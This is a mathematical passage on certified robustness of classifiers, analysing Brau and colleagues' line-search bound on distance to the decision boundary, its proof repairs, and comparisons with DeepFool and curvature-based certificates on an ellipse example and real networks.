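The distance theorem combines the lemmas. Choose α between 0 and 45 degrees, set β = cos 2α, and let σ be the smaller of σ₁(α) and σ₂(β). Then for every x in the tube of radius σ, the line along the gradient meets the boundary, and

d(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ 2cos(α)·d(x).

To see why, write r = d(x) and p = π(x), and let θ be the angle between the search line and the segment from x to p. The angle lemma gives θ < α. The ball of radius r around p has x on its surface, and the tangent plane at p is perpendicular to the segment from x to p. By the thickness lemma, all of the boundary inside the ball lies between two planes parallel to this tangent plane, a near one at distance (1 − β)r from x and a far one at distance (1 + β)r.

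The search line has to advance (1 + β)r in the direction of p to reach the far plane. Because it runs at an angle θ to that direction, it travels a length of

(1 + β)r / cos θ.

The line must still be inside the ball when it gets there, since the thickness lemma does not control the boundary outside the ball. A line that starts on the surface of a ball of radius r, at an angle θ to the direction of the centre, leaves the ball after a length of 2r·cos θ. The far plane comes first if

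(1 + β)/cos θ < 2cos θ, or equivalently β < 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ.

With β = cos 2α and θ < α < 45°, this is always true.

The score has opposite signs at x and at the point where the perpendicular meets the far plane. It keeps one sign from x until p, where it is zero, and takes the opposite sign immediately beyond p because the gradient at p is not zero. A further sign change before the far plane would require another boundary point on the perpendicular, at a distance s ≤ βr from p. The thickness lemma with radius s/β rules this out, because it places every boundary point in the smaller ball of that radius less than s from the tangent plane, and this point would be exactly s from it. The boundary also does not touch the part of the far plane inside the original ball, so the score on all of that part has the sign opposite to that at x.

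So the score has one sign at x and the other where the line meets the far plane. By continuity, it is zero somewhere in between, and the first zero is at

t(x) < (1 + β)r / cos θ < (1 + β)·d(x) / cos α.

Since 1 + cos 2α = 2cos²α, the right-hand side is 2cos(α)·d(x). The tightness factor is therefore ρ = 2cos α, which lies between √2 ≈ 1.41 and 2.

Allowing a larger angle α makes the factor ρ smaller and tighter, because β = cos 2α falls as α grows, which requires a flatter boundary. At α = 10 degrees, the boundary may fill nearly the whole ball (β = 0.94), and ρ = 1.97. At α = 44 degrees, the boundary must be nearly flat (β = 0.03), and ρ = 1.44.

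The lower limit of √2 comes from tying β to α. The proof works for any positive β up to cos 2α, a condition that Brau and colleagues derive in an appendix. The general factor is (1 + β)/cos α, which is 1.12 when α = 10 degrees and β = 0.1. Making α and β small enough brings the factor as close to 1 as we like, though the tube may have to be very thin.

At (1.4, 0.3) in the ellipse, the angle θ is 15.7 degrees and the ball around π(x) has radius 0.361. Inside the ball, the ellipse stays within 0.15 times this radius of its tangent line, so we can take β = 0.15 for this input. The proof then gives t/d ≤ 1.15/cos 15.7° ≈ 1.19. Taking β = cos 2α with α = 16 degrees gives a looser limit of 1.92. The actual ratio is 1.03. Most of the slack is there because the ellipse bends towards this input, so the line meets it well before the far plane.

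The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. At (1.2, 0) the angle is 56 degrees, which is too large for the proof, but the ratio is only 1.11. The lemmas also prove only that suitable radii exist, and computing them requires bounds on the derivatives of f.

### More than two classes

With several classes, let l be the predicted class at x. For each rival class j, the difference F_l − F_j is a binary score, with its own boundary and its own distance d_j(x). The overall distance is the smallest of these:

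d(x) = min d_j(x) over all j ≠ l.

A perturbation that produces a tie between class l and any rival counts as changing the prediction, so d is no larger than any d_j. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction ends at a tie with some rival, so d is at least that rival's d_j. Therefore d equals the smallest d_j.

Brau and colleagues' Closest Boundary strategy runs a separate line search for each rival class j. It computes the gradient of F_l − F_j at x, searches along the line it defines for the first point where F_l and F_j are equal, and records the distance to that point as t_j(x). The estimate t(x) is the smallest of these distances. This takes 9 searches for a classifier with 10 classes and 42 for a traffic sign classifier with 43.

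The two-sided bound carries over. Each t_j is at least d_j, so their minimum is at least d. For the other half, let k be the rival with the nearest boundary. If x lies in the tube for the score F_l − F_k, then

t(x) ≤ t_k(x) ≤ ρ·d_k(x) = ρ·d(x).

The lower bound requires the tube condition only for the nearest rival class. It still holds if the searches for distant classes are very inaccurate or find no crossing. Since we do not know in advance which rival is nearest, a tube radius for the whole classifier has to be small enough for every pair of classes.

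Fast Outer Boundary reduces the work to one search. It uses the single score

L(x) = F_l(x) − max F_j(x) over all j ≠ l,

which is positive where the classifier predicts l and negative where another class wins. The line follows the gradient of L at x, which is the gradient of F_l minus that of the runner-up.

Brau and colleagues also apply the distance theorem to L, but L does not satisfy its assumptions. The maximum in L has a kink wherever two rivals tie for second place, even if every F_j is smooth. If the kink reaches the boundary, which happens where three classes tie, the boundary can have a corner there and the theorem fails.

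For example, a classifier could have the scores 0, −y and −10x for classes A, B and C. It then predicts A where x and y are both positive. At (0.2, 1), B is the runner-up with a score of −1, and C has −2. Fast Outer Boundary therefore searches straight down towards the tie with B, which it reaches after a distance of 1. The tie with C is only 0.2 away, to the left. The estimate is 5 times the true distance, and this ratio stays the same if we scale the input towards the origin by any amount. So no tube, however thin, makes a factor below 2 valid. Closest Boundary finds the exact distance here because both pairwise scores are affine.

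The example also shows a weakness in using the runner-up to choose a direction. The runner-up has the smallest gap in score, but another class may have a nearer boundary if its score rises faster. Where no rivals tie for runner-up, L is the difference between two smooth scores, and the proof can still apply if the part of the boundary near x comes from the same two classes.

### Finding the first crossing

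The theorem concerns the exact first crossing, but a computer can evaluate the score only at selected points along the line. Let g(s) = f(x + s·ν(x)) be the score at distance s along the line, and suppose g(0) > 0.

Bisection starts with an interval where g has opposite signs at the two ends. It evaluates g at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeats. This always converges to a crossing, but not necessarily the first one. Suppose g is positive up to 1.2, negative from there to 3, positive again to 5, and negative afterwards. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 8 first tests 4, where g is positive, so it discards everything below 4 and converges to 5.

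Brau and colleagues reduce this risk by first shrinking the interval. They test the initial upper end b, then b/2, b/4 and so on, up to a set number of halvings, and use the smallest of these distances at which g is negative as the upper end for bisection. In the example, g is negative at 8, positive at 4, negative at 2 and positive at 1, so bisection starts on the interval from 0 to 2 and finds the crossing at 1.2.

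The halving can still miss the first boundary crossing if g soon becomes positive again. If g is negative between 1.2 and 1.8, positive from there to 5, and negative beyond 5, the tests at 4, 2 and 1 all give positive scores. Bisection starts from 8 and again returns 5, more than four times the true value of t. With ρ = 1.5, the supposed lower bound is 3.33, although the prediction changes at a distance of 1.2.

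If the root-finder returns a later crossing instead of the first, the upper bound on d(x) is larger but still valid, because any crossing is a boundary point. The lower bound may fail, even for x in the tube, because it relies on t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x), which the theorem proves only for the first crossing. Ruling out an earlier crossing requires a limit on how much the score can change between tested points. For example, if the score has a known Lipschitz constant L, a score of g(s) at a tested point rules out any crossing within g(s)/L of that point.

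Even when bisection finds the right crossing, the algorithm in the 2023 paper makes t slightly too large, because it returns the upper end of its final interval once the score there is between −0.00005 and zero. This is appropriate for finding an adversarial example but not for computing a lower bound. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also uses bisection to compute certificates, but returns the lower end, so stopping early makes the radius smaller and keeps it sound. This works because the functions in that method are monotone and cannot cross the threshold and come back. A neural network's score along a gradient line may do so, and returning the lower end would not correct the error from a missed crossing.

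Brau and colleagues' other root-finder is Newton's method, which approximates g by its tangent line, moves to where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats. The first step from x has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the exact distance for an affine score. Newton's method usually needs fewer steps than bisection, but each step needs a derivative as well as a score, and a nearly flat score can send it far past the first crossing. From (0.1, 0) in the ellipse, the first step has length 19.95, while the crossing is 1.9 away. Later steps return to the correct crossing because the ellipse has no other boundary in that direction. A network's input space may well have more boundary beyond the first crossing, and the method could converge to that instead. Brau and colleagues believe this is why Newton's method was less reliable than bisection in their tests.

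The line search is attractive because it takes little computation. The thesis *Methods for Certifiable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, 2023) describes a version that computes one gradient and evaluates the network fewer than 20 times. Closest Boundary repeats the search for each rival, but it can stop a search as soon as the lower end of the current interval exceeds the smallest t_j found so far.

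### How DeepFool differs

DeepFool also starts by following the gradient, and its first step for a binary score is the same as Newton's. But it recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction, whereas the line search keeps its first direction. Because its iterates may approach the boundary without crossing it, *DeepFool* lengthens the final perturbation by 2 per cent to reach the other side.

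DeepFool can change direction at each step, which helps at (3, 1.5), where the straight line along the gradient misses the ellipse and t(x) therefore does not exist. The first step leads to about (2.53, 0.57), and the next ones bend towards the ellipse's tip. The path approaches the boundary near (1.98, 0.15), 1.70 from the starting point. The true distance is 1.60, so DeepFool's estimate is about 6 per cent too large before the extra 2 per cent is added.

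DeepFool does worse inside the ellipse. From (1.4, 0.3), its first step overshoots the boundary and changes the prediction, so it stops with a perturbation of length 0.456. The line search in the same direction gives 0.371.

This overshooting also occurs in real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18. The success rate dropped sharply only at about 90 per cent of the original length, whereas perturbations that ended on the boundary would fail after even slight shrinking. Adding a line search at the end reduced the typical perturbation length from 0.19 to 0.16 on a normally trained network, and from 1.73 to 1.40 on one trained to resist attacks.

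The direction of DeepFool's perturbation can be wrong too. The smallest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's often do not. Their attack alternates DeepFool's steps with a correction. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the attack projects the whole perturbation onto the direction of the gradient at the point reached. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, their attack lowered the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 but used 32 gradient computations instead of 14. They cite the angle lemma as part of the geometric background to the correction.

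An iterative attack that aims only for the boundary nearest its current point tends to end up further from the original input than necessary. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) therefore biases each step back towards the original input.

Better attacks give smaller upper bounds, but a perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle is not necessarily the smallest. From (1.2, 0) in the ellipse, the horizontal path meets the boundary at a right angle at the tip and has length 0.8, but the nearest boundary points are 0.72 away. DeepFool and the projection step both stay on the axis because all the gradients along this path are horizontal.

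Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also show that DeepFool's iterations converge to the boundary if the gradient is not too small near x and does not change too quickly. But convergence does not limit the length of the perturbation relative to d(x). Brau and colleagues know of estimates for the average distance to the boundary, but of no error bound for DeepFool at an individual input. The second half of their proof would work for a search along any straight line whose direction is within α of the shortest route, so it would cover DeepFool's final perturbation if its direction met this condition. The angle lemma shows that the gradient at x meets it when x is near the boundary. A guarantee for DeepFool would need a similar limit on the direction of its final perturbation.

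## The trade-off between tightness and the size of the tube

For every angle α below 45 degrees, the distance theorem gives the tightness factor ρ = 2cos α and proves that a tube radius exists, but does not give its size. To calculate a radius, Brau and colleagues take a closed tube Ω of some radius δ around the boundary, in which every input has exactly one nearest boundary point and the gradient is never zero. Let m be the smallest length of the gradient in Ω, and M the largest norm of the Hessian there, which limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance.

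In these terms, the angle lemma holds up to a radius of at least

½ (m/M)(1 − cos α),

and the thickness lemma, with β = cos 2α, up to at least

2 (m/M) cos 2α.

The theorem needs both lemmas, so the smaller radius counts. Substituting cos α = ρ/2 and cos 2α = ρ²/2 − 1 gives

σ(ρ) ≥ (m/M) · min((2 − ρ)/4, ρ² − 2).

The formula also needs a cap at δ, which Brau and colleagues leave out, because m and M describe only the inputs in Ω.

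| ρ | α | Angle lemma, (2 − ρ)/4 | Thickness lemma, ρ² − 2 | Radius from the formula, in units of m/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 44.8° | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1.44 | 43.9° | 0.140 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 1.461 | 43.1° | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1.6 | 36.9° | 0.100 | 0.560 | 0.100 |
| 1.8 | 25.8° | 0.050 | 1.240 | 0.050 |

The first radius falls as ρ grows and the second rises, so the formula is largest where they are equal:

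(2 − ρ)/4 = ρ² − 2, or 4ρ² + ρ − 10 = 0.

The positive solution is ρ* = (√161 − 1)/8 ≈ 1.461, where the radius is about 0.135·m/M. Brau and colleagues single out ρ* and use it in most of their experiments.

### The regularity ratio m/M

The ratio m/M is a length, and rescaling the score does not change it. The direction of the gradient turns by at most M/m radians per unit of distance, so over a distance of m/M it turns by at most one radian, about 57 degrees.

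An affine score has M = 0, so the ratio m/M is infinite and the guarantee holds at any distance. Suppose instead that the score has a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) at distance s from the boundary, and that M also bounds the Hessian on the line segment from that point to the nearest boundary point. The gradient at that boundary point then has length at most M·s, so m/M is at most s and the guaranteed radius is at most 0.135·s. A network whose score flattens out just beyond its boundary therefore has a very thin guaranteed tube, even if the boundary is straight.

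The earlier lower bound on the reach, ε/(2k), is the same kind of ratio. *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (2021) uses a local version, a lemma of Federer's. For any r > 0, the local reach at a boundary point is at least r/2 or the smallest gradient norm within distance r of the point divided by the largest Hessian norm within 2r, whichever is smaller. At the tip of the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1, the best choice of r is 2/3, which gives a lower bound of 1/3. This is closer to the true value of 0.5 than the earlier bound of 0.25.

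For the tube radius of the ellipse, M = 2 everywhere. The smallest gradient in a thin tube of radius δ is at (2 − δ, 0), just inside the tip, and has length 1 − δ/2. A larger δ raises the cap but lowers m, so the best choice makes the two limits equal:

δ = 0.135·(1 − δ/2)/2, which gives δ ≈ 0.065.

For every input within 0.065 of the ellipse, t(x) is at most 1.461 times the true distance. Computing t/d numerically at points in and around the ellipse shows that the same bound holds out to a distance of about 0.9. The guaranteed radius is therefore about 14 times too small in this example, even with exact values of m and M.

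### Where the trade-off is real

The last two rows of the table understate the true tube radius. If t(x) ≤ 1.461·d(x) for every input in a tube, then t(x) ≤ 1.8·d(x) for the same inputs. So the true radius σ(ρ) never shrinks as ρ grows, and the radius of 0.135·m/M is valid for every factor above ρ*. The radius falls in the table because the proof sets ρ = 2cos α. A larger ρ therefore corresponds to a smaller angle α, and the gradient stays within a smaller angle only in a thinner tube.

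The proved trade-off therefore applies only for ρ between √2 and ρ*. As ρ increases over that range, the guaranteed radius rises from zero to 0.135·m/M, while the lower bound t/ρ shrinks by about 3 per cent. Such a small gain in tightness doesn't justify giving up most of the tube, so in practice ρ* is the only factor worth using from this formula.

Even the steep fall towards √2 is avoidable if we use the general factor (1 + β)/cos α instead of tying β to α. For a given ρ we can choose β = ρ·cos α − 1 and pick α so that the two lemmas give equal radii. This happens at cos α = 5/(4ρ + 1), and the guaranteed radius becomes

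(m/M) · 2(ρ − 1)/(4ρ + 1) for 1 < ρ ≤ ρ*.

This formula is not in Brau and colleagues' papers, but it follows from their two lemmas. At ρ = 1.42 it gives 0.126·m/M, compared with 0.016·m/M from the published formula. At ρ = 1.1 it gives 0.037·m/M, while the published formula gives nothing.

### Repairs to the proof

The proofs of the two radii contain the same errors in both the 2022 preprint and the journal version. The radii are still correct, but seeing why takes some work.

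The main problem is that Brau and colleagues confuse two ways of measuring distance. In the angle lemma, they bound an error term by a multiple of the 1-norm of x − p, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This proves the lemma when the 1-norm is small. They then conclude that a small Euclidean distance is enough, because the Euclidean norm never exceeds the 1-norm. This doesn't follow, because a vector can have a small Euclidean norm and a much larger 1-norm. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 entries, the 1-norm can be √784 = 28 times as large. A correct conversion would divide the angle lemma's radius by 28 and the thickness lemma's radius by 784, because the thickness lemma's proof squares the 1-norm.

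The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |a·b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖, avoids the 1-norm altogether. Fix a boundary point p, and let F(z) be the cosine of the angle between ∇f(z) and ∇f(p). At z = p the cosine is 1. Its gradient has Euclidean length at most

‖I − vvᵀ‖ · M/m,

where v is the gradient at z scaled to length 1. Brau and colleagues bound the first factor by 2. Moving from p to x then lowers the cosine by at most 2(M/m)·‖x − p‖. It stays above cos α as long as ‖x − p‖ is less than ½(m/M)(1 − cos α), which is the published radius.

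The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the matrix I − vvᵀ removes the part of a vector along v and leaves the rest unchanged, so its norm is 1 (in two or more dimensions). Without it, the angle lemma holds up to twice the published radius. The two lemmas now balance at cos α = 3/4, which gives ρ = 1.5 and a guaranteed radius of 0.25·m/M, nearly double the earlier maximum.

The thickness lemma needs the same repair. In the Euclidean norm, Taylor's theorem puts a boundary point q at most

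M‖q − p‖² / (2m)

from the tangent plane at p. This is less than β‖q − p‖ when ‖q − p‖ < 2β·m/M, as Brau and colleagues state.

Their thickness lemma has a second flaw, however. It takes the largest Hessian norm only over the boundary, but the approximation error depends on the Hessian along the straight segment from p to q, which usually leaves the boundary. As a one-dimensional counterexample, let f(x) = −sin x near the interval from 0 to π, continued smoothly so that it is positive everywhere outside the interval. This score meets all three of Brau and colleagues' assumptions. Its boundary consists of the points 0 and π, and its second derivative is zero at both, so M is zero when taken only on the boundary. The lemma would then hold at every radius, but a ball around 0 with a radius slightly above π contains the other boundary point, which is far from the "tangent plane" at 0.

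Taking M over the whole tube Ω, as the formula for σ(ρ) already does, removes this problem, provided the radius stays below δ. The sine example shows why the cap at δ matters. In a tube of radius δ = 0.01 around 0 and π, the gradient is nearly 1 and the second derivative nearly 0, so m/M is about 100. Without the cap, the guaranteed radius would be 13.5. But the gradient vanishes at π/2, only 1.57 from both boundary points, so the line search has no direction to follow there.

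### A sharper bound from Taylor's theorem

The derivation below can bring the factor close to 1 more directly, without the angle and thickness lemmas. It is not in Brau and colleagues' papers. It uses the Taylor bound with a quadratic remainder that also appears in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026).

Suppose the Hessian norm is at most M everywhere. Take an input x with f(x) > 0, and write g = ‖∇f(x)‖ > 0 and d = d(x). For any step v,

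|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v| ≤ M‖v‖²/2.

Apply this first to the step from x to a nearest boundary point. The score there is zero and the step has length d, so the linear term lowers the score by at most g·d. Hence

f(x) ≤ g·d + M·d²/2.

A boundary at distance d thus limits how high the score at x can be. Now follow the search line. It runs directly against the gradient, so after a distance s the score is at most

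f(x) − g·s + M·s²/2 ≤ g·d + M·d²/2 − g·s + M·s²/2.

If the right-hand side reaches zero at some s, the score has fallen to zero or below by then, and the line has met the boundary. So t(x) is at most the smallest such s. With u = M·d/g, solving the quadratic equation gives

t(x)/d(x) ≤ (1 − √(1 − 2u − u²))/u.

The square root exists when u² + 2u ≤ 1, that is, when u is at most √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The same argument works for a negative score with the signs reversed.

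For small u the bound is about 1 + u, so it tends to 1 at the boundary. In the tube of radius 0.135·m/M, u is at most 0.135 because g is at least m there. At u = 0.135 the bound is about 1.16, while the published theorem gives 1.461 for the same inputs.

We can also solve for the distance at which a given factor holds. The result is that t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x) whenever

M·d(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ² + 1), for 1 < ρ ≤ 1 + √2.

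Replacing the gradient at x with its minimum m turns this into a tube radius. The table below compares this radius with the earlier ones, in units of m/M. For factors larger than ρ*, the second column repeats the value at ρ*. No column includes the doubling of the angle lemma's radius.

| ρ | Published lemmas, β = cos 2α | Same lemmas, β chosen freely | Taylor bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | none | 0.037 | 0.090 |
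| 1.2 | none | 0.069 | 0.164 |
| 1.42 | 0.016 | 0.126 | 0.278 |
| 1.461 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.294 |
| 1.8 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.377 |

In the last column, the tube shrinks at every level as the factor gets tighter, but it never collapses suddenly. On the ellipse, the guaranteed radius at ρ* rises from 0.065 to about 0.137. The bound is still conservative, because at a point inside the ellipse, 0.1 from the boundary point (1.6, 0.6), it limits the ratio to 1.19, while the actual ratio is 1.001. At the earlier input (1.4, 0.3), u is 0.78 and the bound does not apply.

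The argument does not require a unique nearest point or a bounded boundary, and the gradient has to be non-zero only at x. But the bound M must hold over a larger region than before. A ball of radius ρ·d(x) around x is enough, rather than the whole space, because it contains both the shortest route to the boundary and the relevant part of the search line. ReLU networks are still excluded because their scores have kinks.

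An earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues similarly assumes that the boundary's curvature times d(x) is below a threshold. Under that assumption, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the prediction, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a single random direction, their threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The threshold u ≤ 0.414 does not depend on n, although M may well be larger when n is larger.

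### What a known M makes possible

The two halves of the Taylor argument also bound d(x) without a line search. The lower bound is the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues, (√(g² + 2M·f(x)) − g)/M. The upper bound, which they call an attack certificate, is (g − √(g² − 2M·f(x)))/M. If g² ≥ 2M·f(x), it guarantees that some perturbation of that length changes the prediction.

A six-layer network trained for low curvature classified 56.19 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The lower bound certified 47.16 per cent of the images at a radius of 36/255. The upper bound proved that 645 of the 10,000 images could be flipped within that radius, so at most 49.74 per cent of predictions are both correct and stable. An ordinary attack had already given a tighter limit of 48.46 per cent.

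The curvature certificate is larger than the line-search bound t(x)/ρ* wherever the published formula guarantees that bound, provided the same M is valid around x. Inside the tube of radius 0.135·m/M, the score must stay positive along the search line until a distance of d, so f(x) is at least g·d − M·d²/2. Substituting this into the curvature certificate shows that the certificate is at least 0.88·d(x), while the line-search bound is at most 1.16/1.461 ≈ 0.79 times d(x). The curvature certificate also doesn't require knowing whether x is in the tube.

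Sometimes a known M even gives the exact distance. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the point z that minimises

½‖z − x‖² + η·f(z)

for a multiplier η. If |η| is at most 1/M, the curvature of the first term outweighs any downward curvature of the second, so the problem is convex and an algorithm can find its global minimum. If the minimiser lies on the boundary, it is the boundary point nearest to x. Their method searches for the value of η that gives the best lower bound on d(x), and then checks whether the minimiser lies on the boundary.

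This is guaranteed to succeed for every input closer to the boundary than m/M. For f(x) > 0, the nearest boundary point p satisfies x − p = η·∇f(p), where η = d(x)/‖∇f(p)‖. Since d(x) < m/M, η is below 1/M. The function is therefore convex, and its gradient is zero at p, so p is its minimiser. On the ellipse, the guarantee covers every input within 0.5 of the boundary, a distance equal to the reach.

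Singla and Feizi's results limit how many real inputs a proven tube can contain. They trained fully connected networks with smooth sigmoid units on the MNIST handwritten digits, and considered the boundary between the correct class and the runner-up. With ordinary training, their method found a provably nearest boundary point for 2.24 per cent of test images with a two-layer network, 0.12 per cent with three layers and 0.01 per cent with four. If M is their proven bound, these images include every one within m/M of the boundary, apart from numerical failures, so the smaller tube of radius 0.135·m/M can contain no more of them.

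### Computing M for a network

Those shares fall with depth largely because the proven bound on M grows. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a smooth network as a sum of matrix products, one term per hidden layer, and bound each term using the norms of the weight matrices. Like bounds on Lipschitz constants, the resulting bound is valid but very loose in deep networks. With ordinary training, their average certificate on 150 correctly classified images was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.005 for four.

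Penalising the curvature bound during training largely removed this effect. With a small penalty, the average certificates were 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Somewhat stronger penalties raised the share of images with a provably nearest boundary point to 44, 23 and 20 per cent. The four-layer network lost more accuracy in that comparison, dropping from 98.2 to 95.2 per cent. Singla and Feizi found that the penalty also narrowed the gap between the proven bound and the largest curvature they measured, so part of the gain comes from a tighter bound on M rather than a straighter boundary.

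In their 2022 preprint, Brau and colleagues propose using m/M to guide the design of more regular models. Penalizing M alone can fail to raise this ratio, because shrinking all the scores lowers M without changing m/M. Controlling the ratio also requires a lower bound on the gradient throughout a tube around the boundary, which is harder to obtain than an upper bound on the Hessian. Multiplying layer norms limits how large a derivative can be but does not prevent it from vanishing. The box-cutting procedure of Platt and Sánchez Galán can prove such a lower bound in a few dimensions but not for images. The Taylor bound partly avoids the difficulty by using the gradient at x, which takes one backward pass to compute.

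Better use of curvature may also help. Entesari and Fazlyab use the exact Hessian at x and bound how fast the Hessian can change, which leaves an error that grows with the cube of the distance. Let λ be the larger of zero and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at x, and let H be the bound on the Hessian's rate of change. For perturbations of size up to 3(M − λ)/H, their bound on how far the score can rise is at least as tight as the one based on M. It is most useful at short distances, where a tube argument also applies. They give a layer-by-layer method for computing H for smooth, fully connected networks, and describe it as the first tractable one.

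Brau and colleagues do not compute m or M for the networks in their experiments. They estimate the tube radius from test images instead, so the radii they report are not proven.

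## What a bound valid only near the boundary certifies at a given input

The lower bound t(x)/ρ on the boundary distance d(x) holds only if d(x) is less than the tube radius σ(ρ). We can still bound d(x) from below without knowing whether x is inside the tube, because any input outside it has a boundary distance of at least σ(ρ) by definition.

### The capped certificate

If x is inside the tube, then d(x) ≥ t(x)/ρ. If x is outside, then d(x) ≥ σ(ρ). We may not know which case applies, but the smaller of the two numbers is a valid lower bound in both:

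d(x) ≥ min(t(x)/ρ, σ(ρ)) for every input x.

This is the capped certificate. Any proven lower bound on σ(ρ) can replace σ(ρ), since a smaller cap can only make the certificate smaller.

Brau and colleagues state the result as a decision rule for any radius ε below σ(ρ). If t(x) < ε, the prediction can change within ε. If t(x) > ρε, no perturbation shorter than ε can change it. The rule doesn't require knowing whether x is in the tube. To see why, suppose t(x) > ρε but the boundary is closer than ε. Then x is in the tube because ε < σ(ρ), so t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x) < ρε, a contradiction. The radii the rule certifies are exactly those below both t(x)/ρ and σ(ρ), so the rule is equivalent to the capped certificate.

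We can often tell from the line-search distance t(x) whether x is in the tube. If t(x) < σ(ρ), x is inside, because d(x) ≤ t(x). If t(x) ≥ ρ·σ(ρ), x is outside, because every input in the tube has t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x) < ρ·σ(ρ). For the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 and ρ* = 1.461, the published formula gives a proven tube radius of 0.065, so membership is undecided only when t is between 0.065 and 0.095. The input (1.92, 0) is in that range, with t = 0.08. Its certificate is 0.08/1.461 ≈ 0.055, which is sound whether or not the input is in the tube.

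If the search line from an input never meets the boundary, the input must lie outside the tube, because the distance theorem guarantees a crossing for every input inside it. The certificate is then σ(ρ). At (3, 1.5), for example, the line misses the ellipse and the certificate is 0.065, while the true distance is about 1.60. The certificate is also σ(ρ) if the gradient at x is zero, which leaves the search no direction to follow, because the proven tube contains no such points.

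A program searching along a line for a boundary crossing can stop at a distance of ρ·σ(ρ), since any later crossing gives the same certificate. On the ellipse, this distance is 0.095. The program must still rule out crossings between the points it tests.

With several classes, the certificate for an input predicted as class l is the smallest of the capped bounds for the other classes. Computing it therefore requires tube radii only for the boundaries between l and those classes.

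### What happens without the cap

At (0.5, 0) in the ellipse, t/ρ* is about 1.03, which exceeds the true distance of 0.957. The capped certificate is valid but only 0.065, about a fifteenth of the true distance.

Most of this loss comes from the proof of the tube radius. The true σ(ρ*) is about 0.9, and using it would give a certificate of that size at this input. That value would still cap the certificate, so moving the input a thousand units away from the ellipse would not raise it.

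No input can have a certified radius above σ(ρ), so certified accuracy is zero at any larger radius, even for a classifier that is correct and stable on every test image. The local Lipschitz certificate min(|f(x)|/L_R, R) is also capped, at R. But the tube radius is the same for every input, while we can choose R separately for each one and enlarge it as long as we can bound the slope in the larger ball.

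The capped certificate holds for every ρ with a proven tube radius, so we can compute t(x) first and then pick the ρ that gives the largest certificate. With the tube radii from the Taylor bound in the previous section, the cap is largest at ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. On the ellipse, this raises the cap to about 0.19, nearly three times the published value. For inputs very close to the boundary, a smaller ρ gives a larger certificate.

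### Certificates from curvature alone

Proving σ(ρ) takes a Hessian bound M and a gradient bound m around the boundary. If M holds over the whole input space, the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues needs neither m nor the tube:

d(x) ≥ (√(g² + 2M|f(x)|) − g) / M,

where g is the length of the gradient at x. At (0.5, 0), the score is −0.9375, g is 0.25 and M is 2. The certificate is therefore (√3.8125 − 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.851, or 89 per cent of the true distance. The table gives the same calculation for other inputs. The numbers follow from the formulas and do not appear in the papers, which do not use this example.

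| Input | d | t/ρ*, no cap | Capped certificate | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.95, 0) | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.065 | 0.385 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.957 | 1.027 (false) | 0.065 | 0.851 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.998 | 1.300 (false) | 0.065 | 0.974 |
| (0, 0) | 1.000 | no direction | 0.065 | 1.000 |
| (3, 1.5) | 1.60 | no crossing | 0.065 | 0.835 |

The curvature certificate is larger in every row, and at the centre it is exact. The score there is −1 and the gradient is zero, so the score can rise by at most M·r²/2 = r² within a distance r. Reaching zero therefore takes a distance of at least 1.

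The tube can still help, for example, at an input where the score is close to zero but no boundary is nearby. Suppose M is 2 and the score has a local minimum of 0.0001 far from the boundary. The curvature certificate there is only 0.01, because the score and the bound M do not rule out a boundary 0.01 away. A proven lower bound m on the gradient throughout the tube can rule it out, because any input with a smaller gradient, such as this minimum, must lie outside the tube.

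The other situation is a score that is smooth near the boundary but varies wildly elsewhere. The tube argument requires the bound M to hold only near the boundary, whereas the curvature certificate requires it to hold around the input. This difference is hard to exploit in practice, because bounding the curvature near the boundary requires knowing where the boundary is.

The comparison with an ordinary Lipschitz certificate has a simple answer. For a binary score with Lipschitz constant L, a condition given by Entesari and colleagues reduces to

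M ≤ 2L(L − g)/|f(x)|.

The curvature certificate is at least as large as |f(x)|/L when M is at or below a threshold. With L = 10, g = 2 and a score of 4, that threshold is 40, and at M = 40 both certificates equal 0.4. The condition is easiest to meet when g, the slope at x, is far below L, the steepest slope anywhere.

### Bounding the curvature of deep networks

A useful M is easy to find for an ellipse but hard to find for a network. Entesari and colleagues build it up one layer at a time. Let h(x) = q(p(x)), where p is the part of the network computed so far and q is the next layer. Write L for a Lipschitz constant and K for a limit on how fast the derivative can change. Then

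K_h ≤ L_q·K_p + K_q·L_p².

The derivative of h is the product of the derivatives of q and p. The first term comes from the change in p's derivative, which q can magnify by at most L_q. The second term comes from the change in q's derivative. Moving the input of h by some distance moves the input of q by up to L_p times as much, and multiplying by p's derivative adds another factor of up to L_p.

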